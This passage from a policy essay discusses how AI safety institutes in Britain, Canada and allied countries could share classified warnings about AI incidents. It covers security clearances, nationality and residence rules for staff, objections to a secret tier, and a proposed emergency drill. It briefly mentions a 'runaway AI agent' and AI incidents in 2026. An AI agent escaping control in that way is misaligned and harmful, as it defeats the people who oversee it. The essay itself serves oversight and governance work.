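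Finally, everyone else needs an open channel that carries the sanitised warning out and brings information back, because a hospital in Singapore may have logs that explain the Canadian message. If the institutes in Singapore and Seoul receive a test they can repeat, they can contribute evidence as well as read a conclusion. The network could provide this channel for the institutes, and the cyber centres could provide it for the hospitals.

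### Who can get a clearance

AI researchers come from many countries, so the best person to examine a model may not be a citizen of the country examining it. The UK's AI Security Institute opens its technical posts to "almost all nationalities" and offers help with visas, according to its *Careers* page, though non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Grimm gives this openness and better pay than government usually offers as two of the reasons the institute has done reasonably well at attracting experts.

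The vetting rules pull the other way. Recruitment pages show how much the requirements vary within one institute.

| Post | Nationality | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Technical posts in general | Almost any | Varies; some posts need none |
| Cyber and autonomous systems team | Potentially any | Pre-employment check; eligibility for a Counter Terrorism Check strongly preferred |
| Chemical and biological research scientist, 2026 | No general ban stated | Security Check, then Developed Vetting |
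| Chemical and biological senior software engineer | UK nationals only, including dual nationals | Security Check, possibly Developed Vetting |

The AI Security Institute, a civilian body, already has a security-cleared chemical and biological team. The institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* requires Developed Vetting, the clearance for TOP SECRET documents, for appointment to the team, although the software engineer may need only a Security Check. Despite these clearances, the team shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

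The cyber team needs much less vetting, though it studies the kind of behaviour behind most of the incidents of 2026. According to its recruitment page, the team normally requires only a Counter Terrorism Check, which does not give access to SECRET documents. Some members may hold higher clearances, since the institute can require them for particular posts. The institute would probably have plenty of people who could read an intercepted message about a nerve agent, but if the message were about a runaway AI agent, the people with the right skills might not be allowed to read it.

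Foreign nationals face two obstacles, residence and citizenship. The AI Security Institute's general page gives the usual minimum as two years of recent British residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert requires five years for a Security Check and around ten for Developed Vetting, while the team's general advert requires only five of the last ten years for Developed Vetting. A researcher who moved to London when the institute opened in November 2023 would have lived there for about three years by December 2026, long enough for a Security Check under the general page's rule but not under the research post's. She would meet the residence requirement for Developed Vetting in late 2028 under the team's general advert, but not until around late 2033 under the other two.

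A researcher's citizenship can still be a barrier. An earlier advert from the AI Security Institute, *Research Scientist*, describes the criteria for Developed Vetting as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The engineering post, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, is open only to UK nationals. The 2026 application form for the research post asks whether candidates are citizens of any Five Eyes country. It gives no reason, but the answer would affect which documents a person could read. A cleared Canadian in London could be on a release list that leaves out her cleared French colleague.

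These pages do not show how many of the institute's staff are foreign or how many hold each clearance. A simple calculation suggests that who holds clearances matters more than how many people do. Suppose an emergency needs three specialisms, and the institute has two experts in each. If each expert has an even chance of being cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared in a given specialism is 75%, and the chance of covering all three specialisms is 0.75³, or about 42%. But if managers choose one expert in each specialism for vetting, three clearances are enough to cover all three.

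Pay is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The institute advertises the same range, £65,000 to £145,000, for the vetted chemical and biological team and for the cyber team. A higher salary might persuade more people to accept vetting, but it would not help those who lack ten years of residence. Staff exchanges could help more, if Britain accepted a Canadian tester's existing clearance instead of repeating the vetting. The tester could then read what Canada was entitled to see and would already know the testers in London when an emergency began. That seems a good reason for the two governments to move from exploring exchanges to arranging one.

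### Objections to a secret tier

A mixed design divides countries into those that see the evidence and those that receive a summary. France hosted the Paris meeting and belongs to the institute network, but it would be outside the Five Eyes channel. Its officials might resent that, or doubt a warning they could not check, as French and German officials doubted the American forecast about Ukraine.

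The division already exists, though. Britain learned of the secret encryption weaknesses through classified channels, while other countries may have heard only the public warning. Britain has also looked for partners outside Five Eyes. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, naming France and Germany alongside Canada. A mixed design would at least make the division explicit and guarantee the outer group something. The warning could include a statement that it rests on secret evidence and a test that French experts can run. France could also join particular cases through separate security agreements. Some distrust would remain, especially when the summary had to leave out the evidence that made the analysts confident.

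The more serious worry is that the secret group would gradually take over the important work. Any report that includes an intercept takes the intercept's classification, and a cautious official may find it easier to keep the whole report secret than to separate the classified parts from the rest. The best testers would then spend their time on work that the network never sees, and the open channel would handle only benchmarks. Staff without clearances, many of them foreign, might reasonably wonder whether they had a future at the institute.

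The chemical and biological team is modest evidence against this, since it still reports to companies and allies, but nobody outside can tell what proportion of its findings it withholds. The Paris promise to publish non-sensitive findings does not settle the matter either, because each signatory can decide what is sensitive. Under a stricter rule, the record of every model test would be open by default, and a named official would have to give reasons for making any part of it secret. The institutes could also publish a yearly count of the tests they had withheld, without revealing the contents, so that the other members could spot a sharp rise in secrecy.

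The complaint that nobody has used either text in an emergency is harder to answer. The encryption warnings came 50 days after the UK–Canada announcement and 23 days after the Paris declaration, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed, but there is no public sign that officials relied on either text. Britain could not have passed an American secret to Canada on its own authority. The June export controls would also have defeated the partnership in its present form, because neither institute could have run Mythos 5, though they could have discussed it over a secure line.

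Britain and Canada could at least test the parts they control. One evening, without warning the testers, the Canadian institute could send London a fictional secret report about a model that both institutes can run. Observers would record how long it took to find someone with clearance, open the secure room, run the test and get an approved summary to Paris, Tokyo and Singapore. If nobody in London could open the report before morning, the two governments would learn this before a real emergency.
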